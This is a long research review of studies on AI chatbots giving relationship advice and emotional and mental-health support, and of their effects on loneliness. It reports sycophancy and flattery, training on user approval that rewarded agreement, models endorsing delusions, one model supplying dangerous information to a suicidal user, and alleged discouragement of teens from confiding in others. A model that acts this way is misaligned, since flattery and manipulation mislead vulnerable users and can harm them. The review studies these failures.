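Anthropic used these patterns to train its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It wrote artificial conversations about relationships in which the user criticised Claude's first assessment or gave a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

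Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave them part of each conversation as if they had written the earlier replies themselves, which makes the test hard because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other domains.

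In one conversation, a person asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept changing its answer when the person pushed back. Opus 4.7 explained that the messages themselves were not clingy, but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. That reply was honest about the person's anxiety without condemning them for it.

The test used only conversations in which earlier models had already failed, so the halved rate doesn't mean that sycophancy in everyday relationship chats fell from 25% to 12%. This choice may also have favoured the new models, because a model with different weaknesses would do better on its predecessors' failures even if it failed just as often elsewhere.

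Anthropic also cannot attribute the improvement to the new training data alone, because many things change between one model and the next, and the company did not report on a version of Opus 4.7 that lacked only the relationship training. The improvement in unrelated domains could mean that the effect of that training carried over, or that some other change made the model franker in general.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

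Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophancy affects the people who receive it. To show that it is common, they first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

The human figure for comparison is 0% only because the researchers had picked posts with that verdict. According to the 2025 preprint of the paper, the models also had to give a verdict with no explanation, so random guessing would have produced about the same score as the models'. But on 3,027 general requests for advice, the models also endorsed people's actions far more often than human advisers did, which is harder to explain by guessing.

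Three experiments with 2,405 Americans compared an agreeing AI with a disapproving one. In two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the same forum and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The agreeing version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

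The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeing version compared with the disapproving one, on scales of about seven points.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source label varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
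| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair meant agreeing that one should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about oneself. It fell by about a tenth in the live chats, where people could weigh the chatbot's opinion against real memories. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a letter to the other person, and 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

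Agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. The researchers raise this as a possible cause of the harm, but they did not test it separately.

People trusted a reply less when the researchers labelled it as AI than when they thought a person had written it, but the label did not detectably reduce the reply's effect on their view of the dispute. The AI label penalty therefore seems to make replies less comforting without making them less influential. Agreement had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, and regular users often describe chatbots that way.

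These experiments compared an agreeing chatbot with one instructed to treat people's behaviour as morally unacceptable, so they don't show how agreeing compares with saying nothing. Some of the difference may have arisen because the stern model persuaded people to apologise. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, and found that people often took attempts at neutral replies as approval.

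It is also unclear how many people in the live chats should have apologised. Nobody heard the other side of their conflicts, and some may have been right not to apologise. The forum's verdict is a firmer standard for judging the imagined disputes, but it reflects the norms of a mostly American community. Participants also gave their ratings immediately after the chat, so the ratings measure what they intended to do, not whether they did it.

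### Why warmth and accuracy pull apart

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that it is hard to remove a chatbot's flattery while keeping its warm manner. They took real conversations between people and chatbots (1,617, according to the paper's 2025 preprint) and had each reply rewritten with more empathy, informality and validation but the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and models from Meta, Mistral and Qwen, on the rewritten replies.

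The questions in the test had checkable answers, covering general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points. Emotional messages made the gap wider:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
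|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 points |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

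To check whether any further training would have done the same harm, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept nearly all of their ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not become less capable in general. When the researchers gave two models written instructions to be warm instead of retraining them, the increase in errors was smaller and less consistent.

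Their explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other. A model that learns from human writing picks up both habits, and strengthening one strengthens the other. This is plausible, and it would explain why a user's sadness makes the problem worse, since people soften the truth most for a friend who is already upset.

When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the same advice in a friendly or a machine-like tone, the tone made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This is compatible with the findings on warmth training, because that training changed what the models told people, while Cheng and colleagues kept the content fixed. A warm tone may do little harm on its own if the advice stays honest.

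The size of the effect won't carry over directly from flat-Earth questions to quarrels, because a quarrel has no answer key. The five models date from 2024. The researchers also trained them for warmth without rewarding accuracy, whereas a company could reward both. Anthropic's results with Opus 4.7 suggest that developers can reduce agreement on purpose, though the results don't show how this affected the model's warmth.

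### Conversations that people liked and later regretted

Single quarrels are among the milder cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call disempowerment in about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A conversation is disempowering in this sense if it leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or having acted against their values. Transcripts rarely show whether this has happened, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for it.

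Severe cases were rare. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and in about 1 in 2,100 the user handed over moral judgement to a severe degree. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8% according to the paper and about 9.5% according to a chart on Anthropic's website.

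In some of the severe conversations about romantic relationships, Claude called partners "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told users to leave or block them, having heard only the user's account. Users asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "does he love me", and accepted the answers. In other conversations, Claude wrote the exact messages for users to send, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait. The researchers found about 50 cases in which users had sent messages that Claude had written or coached and then regretted it, some of them writing "It wasn't me."

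Most people who send a message drafted by a chatbot presumably come to no harm. But the apology that the chatbot offered to draft at midnight has to express what the woman thinks she did wrong, and if the chatbot hasn't asked her, its draft will be a guess.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's moral judgements or scripts, but people who had adopted false beliefs, and often acted on them, still rated their conversations well.

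The contrast between early approval and later regret is partly a result of the method. The researchers often knew that someone had acted on a script only because the person came back to complain, and people who complain seldom give a thumbs up. Anyone who sent the message and was pleased, or regretted it and never returned, would be missing. This problem doesn't affect the higher ratings for the other conversations, though people who rate conversations are not typical users.

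Those ratings matter because companies train models on them. The researchers tested a model used in Anthropic-style training to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used its scores to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over someone's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change how often the replies were disempowering.

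### The flattering GPT-4o and its cooler successor

OpenAI gave users' approval too much weight in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

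The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update scored well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, while some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

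In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The opposite complaint came in August, after OpenAI launched GPT-5 on the 7th and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. Within a day, OpenAI promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

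*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, and 402 of them (27%) expressed attachment to the model or a sense of companionship. Other posts came from people who had built their work around it or resented losing their choice of model. One user accused GPT-5 of "ignoring user emotions". Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, found posts in Japanese and English that described GPT-4o as a trusted partner or an AI boyfriend, closer to how people talk about companion apps.

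These users missed the kind of model that OpenAI had described as more balanced, not the April update, which had been gone for months. But that kind of model was hardly severe. Cheng and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, well before the update, and chose their imagined disputes from cases in which it had sided with someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Users may have valued the model's warmth, its agreement or both, and we can't tell which from their posts.

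OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates its popularity among those who could choose it, because only paying subscribers had access to the restored model. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people.

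### Whether a challenge can come too soon

Making chatbots disagree more is not a simple solution, because someone who has just confessed something shameful may hear the first critical remark as the judgement they were afraid of and stop talking. They might then never say that they were more at fault than they first admitted, or that the partner they quarrelled with has been hitting them. Regular users' complaints about premature advice and scripted referrals support this worry.

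The experiments by Cheng and colleagues can't show when a chatbot should challenge a user, because the disapproving model disapproved from the start. But after eight rounds with a model that treated their behaviour as unjustified, people rated their willingness to use it again only 0.6 points lower than those who had talked to the agreeing model. However, the researchers paid participants to finish and chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. Disapproval might put people off more outside the study, where they can close the app at any time.

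Gentler disagreement may have even less of a downside, since readers in the study by Chi and colleagues did not give lower ratings to GPT-5.6's less agreeable, therapist-style replies. But those readers were judging replies to other people's problems, so they had no reason to feel ashamed.

The argument about timing supports listening before challenging, but not leaving the challenge out, which can easily happen. If the woman feels better after one soothing reply, she goes to bed without hearing the doubt the chatbot had held back for later. Since people often take a neutral reply as approval, she may also think she has already heard its opinion.

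Disapproval has a further problem. Citing Rogers, Sharma and colleagues argue that a chatbot that replaces a user's values with its own takes something away from the user, even when the advice is well meant. A chatbot that orders the woman to apologise makes the decision for her, and so does one that tells her she owes her sister nothing. On their scale, the best replies help people work out their own values and offer more than one way of seeing the situation. They make an exception for acute crises, where safety comes first.

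A question can often do this without sounding like an accusation. Asking "What had she said just before?" lets the woman keep talking, and her answer may change her view of the evening. The same question could be cruel to someone describing a violent partner, because it suggests that they provoked the violence. A chatbot would do better to ask that person whether they are safe.

Researchers could test the timing by having the same model raise a doubt in its first reply to some people and in its fourth reply to others. They could compare how much each group went on to disclose, and ask a week later whether the two sides had spoken. They would need to include those in the second group who left before the fourth reply, since these people would have received only the comforting replies.

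## Replies to people in serious distress

OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) asked people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health problems why they confide in chatbots. The most common reason was that they did not want to burden or worry anyone.

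### Sparing other people

The researchers collected Reddit posts that mentioned both AI and severe distress, and sorted what people described in 230 of them into 27 themes. They then used the themes to survey 202 American adults. All had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year, and all had also experienced suicidal thoughts, self-harm, emergency or inpatient care, or a diagnosed condition that was causing symptoms or needed treatment. About half had thought about suicide that year.

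Most were not cut off from professional help, since 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

| Reason for turning to AI instead of a person | Share |
|---|---|
| Not wanting to burden or worry someone | 62% |
| Fear of judgement or misunderstanding | 53% |
| Having no one they trusted to talk to | 40% |
| Being unable to afford professional help | 31% |
| Professional help not being available soon enough | 29% |
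| Thinking the problem was not serious enough for a professional | 28% |
| Fear of what might happen if they told a professional | 21% |

At least 22% of the participants worried about being a burden but did not say they had no one to trust. This minimum assumes that everyone who had no one to trust also worried about being a burden. Some fears about professionals were practical. One participant was afraid of going into hospital because nobody would be there to watch a husband with Alzheimer's disease.

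Not wanting to burden others can be considerate, but in a suicidal person it may also be a warning sign. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, the belief that others would be better off without you contributes to the wish to die. In *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a protocol developed by clinicians for chatbot replies lists feeling like a burden among the signs of elevated risk. Not wanting to wake a friend is a much milder thought, but the survey question did not distinguish it from feeling like a burden.

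A chatbot can truthfully say that it doesn't mind being woken, but the person still doesn't know whether a friend would mind. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated how inconvenient helping would be. Someone who confides only in a chatbot never finds out whether they have made this mistake, or whether their fear of being judged was justified.

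### Where users and clinicians disagree

More than half of participants (57%) often used AI to get through moments of intense distress. Similar shares used it to make sense of a particular event or as a regular outlet, and one participant used it to organise thoughts before therapy. AI was the only support used by 16% (about 33 people), roughly 23 of whom had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year.

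Clinicians mostly recommend using AI to assist practitioners, and advise against using it to treat people on its own or as a crisis resource. The American Psychological Association calls general-purpose chatbots "unpredictable" in crises. Many participants were using chatbots in the way that clinicians advise against.

Participants also disagreed about what a chatbot should do when someone says they are thinking about suicide. The most popular of six possible replies acknowledged the person and then showed crisis resources. Opinion was split on connecting the person to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. On average, people without suicidal thoughts ranked replies that offered resources or a handover 1.30 places higher than replies that continued the conversation. People with two or more signs of high risk also preferred replies that offered outside help, but by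 only 0.07 places.

Referrals alone may not achieve much. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support to 89% of participants, and nearly all of them approved, but people who received this suggestion more often were not detectably more likely to contact a professional. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00), but may not have been the cause, because a chatbot is more likely to recommend a friend to someone who has mentioned having one.

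Three quarters of participants often found the conversations helpful, and only 3% often found them harmful. People with suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits as the others but more reliance on chatbots and more harmful experiences. Overall, 54% said a chatbot had encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among people without active suicidal thoughts, 44% said this, compared with 67% of those with them and 19 of the 21 people who had been in a psychiatric hospital that year.

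Heavier use does not explain this pattern, since these experiences were unrelated to how often people used AI. People in severe distress may raise subjects that chatbots handle badly. The researchers relied on people's memories and did not see the conversations, so they could not check what the chatbots had written or whether it made anyone worse.

### Stigma behind a gentle tone

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave five models descriptions of invented people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or everyday troubles. They then asked questions from a survey of American attitudes, such as whether the model would work closely with the person, live next door to them or expect them to be violent.

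The researchers gave the models a summary of good therapeutic practice, which included not stigmatising people. GPT-4o still gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75% of the time, rising to 43% and 79% for alcohol dependence. Most models also showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia than towards people with depression, and none showed stigma towards people with daily troubles.

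A chatbot has no neighbours, so its answers to such questions may not predict how it treats a user. But they help explain how a model can be gentle with the person typing while making prejudiced assumptions about a kind of person. A man who tells a chatbot that he drinks every day may get patience and praise for his honesty. If his sister asks the same chatbot whether to give him a job in her shop, it may advise against it on the assumption that people who drink are unreliable.

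A chatbot can give a tolerant answer for intolerant reasons. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, extended the test to eight models and had them write out their reasoning. One model answered "probably willing" when asked about a woman with depression marrying into the family, partly on the grounds that her condition was treatable. This implies it might reject someone whose condition was untreatable.

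The more capable Claude models gave less stigmatising final answers than weaker ones, but their reasoning did not improve in the same way. The researchers work for BetterHelp, which sells therapy, and they used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade all the reasoning, including its own. The newest models they tested were from 2025, so the results don't show whether 2026 models still have this problem.

### Statements a therapist would challenge

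In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues wrote ten messages suggesting suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive behaviour. In one message, a person was puzzled that everyone treated them normally "when I know I'm actually dead." To count as appropriate, a reply had to tell the person that they were probably alive. None of the language models' replies did so, though all of them invited the person to say more. The therapy app Noni replied with sympathy for the person's "difficult feelings after passing away".

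The models replied inappropriately at least 20% of the time overall, while 16 human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time. Models handled mania well and replied appropriately to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model replied appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time. In one suicide test, GPT-4o expressed sympathy and recommended a mental health professional, then gave the person the dangerous information they had asked for. A rater judging only warmth might have scored that reply highly.

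Some newer models do much better on delusions, but others do not. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and had models write the next reply in each. GPT-4o showed behaviours such as endorsing a delusion in 50% of the relevant tests, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4. Two other newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, did worse than GPT-4o, at 64% and about 70%. GPT-5.4 helped people towards harm in fewer than 1% of the tests for that behaviour.

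However, GPT-5.4 actively discouraged harm only 63% of the time. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, failures to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. People in distress may well have conversations this long, and a test that starts with an empty chat would miss the increase.

### What a responsible listener does

If someone says that everyone would be better off without them, a purely accepting friend might answer, "I understand, you've been through so much." That is kind, but the friend still doesn't know whether the person is in danger. A responsible friend would ask directly, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* (Campbell, Babb and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that talking to young people about suicide does not increase the risk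 of attempts, though people often fear that the question will plant the idea.

The friend would also find out whether the person is safe tonight, stay on the phone or go round, and ring again the next day. They would bring in someone else, such as a relative, a doctor or a crisis line (988 in the United States, by call or text), and call emergency services if the danger was immediate. They can do all of this without condemning anyone. It is better to involve others with the person's agreement, but the friend should not promise secrecy.

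A chatbot can ask someone directly whether they are thinking about suicide and suggest whom to call. But it usually waits for the user to write again, and it can't sit with them until help arrives.

Campbell and colleagues tested how well chatbots advise someone trying to help a suicidal friend. They described a friend who had attempted suicide before to three chatbots in spring 2023 and to seven in August 2024. Teenagers sometimes ask about themselves by asking about a friend. Two people trained as school counsellors rated the answers.

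Every chatbot was non-judgemental in both years. But in 2023, none of the three addressed how immediate the danger might be or said that there were better options than suicide. In 2024, all seven addressed the danger and six mentioned better options. Six of the seven gave the 988 number in 2024, up from one of the three in 2023. Some of the improvement may be due to two questions the researchers added in 2024, partly to draw out more about the danger. Microsoft's Copilot produced an unrequested picture of a suicide, a serious failure that would not show up in a rating of its tone.

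### Noticing distress that nobody announces

Recent models are better at responding to risk than at asking about it. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models, many in several configurations, in conversations with simulated patients on subjects including suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Scores averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement and were also close to the maximum for supportive conversation. Scores for exploring the risk, which includes asking the questions needed to understand it, averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22 to 93. Some of the researchers work for Kivira Health, a British company. Simulated patients may also be easier to question than real ones.

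GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score in that study, but it did badly when the user revealed distress in passing. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three mental health support workers in London. They wrote an everyday conversation of 21 user messages about things like replying to a friend and cooking pasta, and inserted five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as poor sleep and loss of appetite. The signs appeared either together in the last message or one at a time throughout the conversation.

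Two of the support workers decided how the model should respond in its last message, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside and addressing the person's safety first. They expected almost the same response whether the signs of distress appeared together or separately.

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
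|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 usually suggested support, but less firmly than the support workers wanted, so the 3% figure does not mean that it nearly always ignored the person. The standard reflects the judgement of two people from one service. The models ran without the extra instructions, safety filters and memory that consumer apps may add, so ChatGPT might respond differently.

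Still, this matters for people who gradually start confiding in a general chatbot. Someone who opens a therapy program has already said that something is wrong, but someone asking for help with emails may mention on Monday that they aren't sleeping and on Thursday that they have stopped seeing friends. Claude's results show that models can connect such remarks much more often than most do. Peart and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how far each company tells its models to look beyond the user's request, though they did not test this.

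### Lawsuits and company safeguards

In August 2025, the parents of a Californian teenager sued OpenAI for wrongful death, according to Peart and colleagues. In January 2026, Google and the companion-chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

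On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. Arizona further alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they have told it. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages.

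The courts have not ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. In August 2026, it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around suicide. All the incidents in the suits may predate that version, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

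OpenAI and Anthropic report large improvements, measured against standards they chose themselves. OpenAI worked with more than 170 experts on an update to GPT-5 in October 2025. The share of replies about suicide and self-harm that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. For other mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a rise from 27% to 93%. Anthropic reported appropriate responses in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

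OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user nominate a friend, relative or carer for ChatGPT to alert. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message asking them to check in with the user, with no details of the chat.

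The feature works only if the user has nominated someone in advance and that person has accepted. People who confide in a chatbot because they don't want to worry their friends may be the least likely to nominate anyone.

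## What weeks of daily chatting did

Students who chatted with a supportive AI every day for two weeks were about as lonely afterwards as students who had written one sentence a day in a journal. Students who texted a randomly chosen classmate became less lonely. Ratings of single messages and five-minute conversations would not have predicted this, because AI usually did well in them.

Most of the longer studies measured loneliness, the feeling of having less connection with other people than one wants. But many people who confide in a chatbot want something else, such as relief after a quarrel.

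### Two weeks of texting

The trial began as a University of British Columbia thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), and appeared in a psychology journal in 2026. Ruo-Ning Li recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many had just left their friends and families. Li randomly assigned them to one of three daily tasks on Discord, a messaging app: texting another first-year student, chatting with an AI "friend" called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. The journal group helped rule out the possibility that any small daily routine would have the same effect.

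Before the trial and again on day 15, the students answered questions about feeling left out or lacking companionship, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Li asked them to send at least one message a day, but both chatting groups sent about eight to ten a day. The table uses figures from 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It also includes what Li told Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, about the week after the trial, when the chat rooms stayed open.

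| Daily activity | Fall in loneliness | Continued by choice afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Texting a fellow student | About 9% | 33% |
| Chatting with Sam | About 2% | 14% |
| Writing one sentence | About 2% | 3% |

Only the fall among students who texted a person was statistically significant, and it was modest. A student whose answers averaged 2.0 on a four-point scale would have moved to about 1.8. The students who texted a person also felt less isolated and more positive, while those who chatted with Sam did not.

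Students did report less negative feeling after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. That result may be more relevant to the woman from the birthday dinner, because she was ashamed that night and not necessarily lonely.

### What Sam says about idealised support

Li's team designed Sam as an ideal friend, using research on what makes people feel close. Sam acknowledged and validated feelings, showed enthusiasm about good news, and asked follow-up questions. Computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania gave it a memory, so it could bring up a barbecue that a student had mentioned three days earlier. It wrote casually and used emojis, like a first-year student. Li compared its instructions to a description of a perfect roommate who always listens and never judges.

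Sam therefore avoided two faults users often find in general chatbots: forgetting earlier conversations and asking too few questions. If only those faults kept a chatbot from easing loneliness, Sam should have done better than a journal.

A lack of warm words does not explain Sam's failure either. The researchers had a GPT model rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and it scored Sam's messages higher than the students' for empathy and engagement. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, so the rater may have favoured a style like its own, but human raters in other studies have also preferred AI replies.

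The same analysis found that students showed much less empathy to Sam than to each other. Li suspects this is why Sam didn't help, because people feel that they matter when they can support someone else. With a chatbot, Li said, "you never have the chance to give something back." On Li's account, idealised support is easy to accept because the chatbot has no needs, but this also deprives the user of part of what makes a friendship valuable.

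Other explanations are possible. Two first-year students can be homesick together, and "me too" from someone in the same position may help more than a carefully written reply. A classmate can also invite someone to a study group, as Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. Li randomised who the students talked to but not these features of the conversations, so the trial can't show which of them mattered. A new trial could test Li's explanation by pairing some students with a classmate told to listen and never mention their own troubles. If that classmate reduced loneliness just as much, giving support back could not be essential.

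The comparison also slightly favoured the human partners, because the paired students had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. Most participants were not very lonely to begin with. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 100 students, so there were only about 50 pairs. A trial this small could easily miss a small benefit or harm from the chatbot. The researchers say the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier.

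### A month of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which tested ChatGPT itself, using GPT-4o. The researchers asked people to talk to it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They analysed data from 981 people and more than 300,000 messages.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of topic type and way of talking to the chatbot. Some people received a personal prompt each day, such as "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life." Others received an impersonal one, such as one about how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything. Within each of these groups, some people typed, some spoke to a chatbot with a neutral, professional voice, and some spoke to one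 with a more expressive voice.

The trial measured four outcomes:

- Loneliness.
- Time spent with other people, including family and friends.
- Emotional dependence, meaning distress at being without the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.
- Problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

Fang and colleagues published two analyses with different conclusions. The first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025), reported that people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though these advantages faded with heavy use. It also reported that personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones. The revised version found no significant effect of topic or voice on any of the four outcomes. 404 Media still quoted the earlier findings in 2026, but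 the revised analysis should replace them.

Across all groups, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and spent slightly less time with other people. The trial compared different kinds of chatting but had no group that didn't use ChatGPT, so neither change can be attributed to it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the change of season could have had the same effect.

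### Why heavy use is hard to interpret

One result remained after the revision. People who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end of the study, spent less time with others, and showed more dependence and problematic use. In the first version, use was linked much more strongly to dependence than to problematic use.

Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required five, and the highest was just under 28 minutes. Dependence was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. So the trial provides little evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night.

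The researchers assigned the topic and the voice, but participants chose how long to talk. Suppose two people start the month equally lonely, and one goes through a breakup in the second week. That person may spend more time with ChatGPT, see fewer friends and finish the month lonelier, even if the chatbot did no harm or helped a little. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that cannot remove the effect of something that happened later. According to the MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang said the researchers were wary of people concluding that heavier use is necessarily harmful.

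The same problem affects the links with people's attitudes. Those who trusted ChatGPT more, or saw it as a friend, were more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers measured these attitudes only after the month was over, so dependence could have produced the trust.

### Whom people would turn to next

Shi and colleagues used the same trial to examine whom participants would choose for venting or talking about personal issues. Participants answered before and after the month, and could pick a chatbot, a person online, a person face to face, or several of these. The share who picked a chatbot rose from 25% to 32%, and the share who picked a person fell from 82% to 77%.

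| Assigned topic | Would choose a chatbot: before → after | Would choose a person: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The people who discussed impersonal topics are a useful control group, since they also used ChatGPT every day. Their preferences barely changed. Daily personal conversations therefore apparently made people want to confide in the chatbot, an effect that daily use alone did not have.

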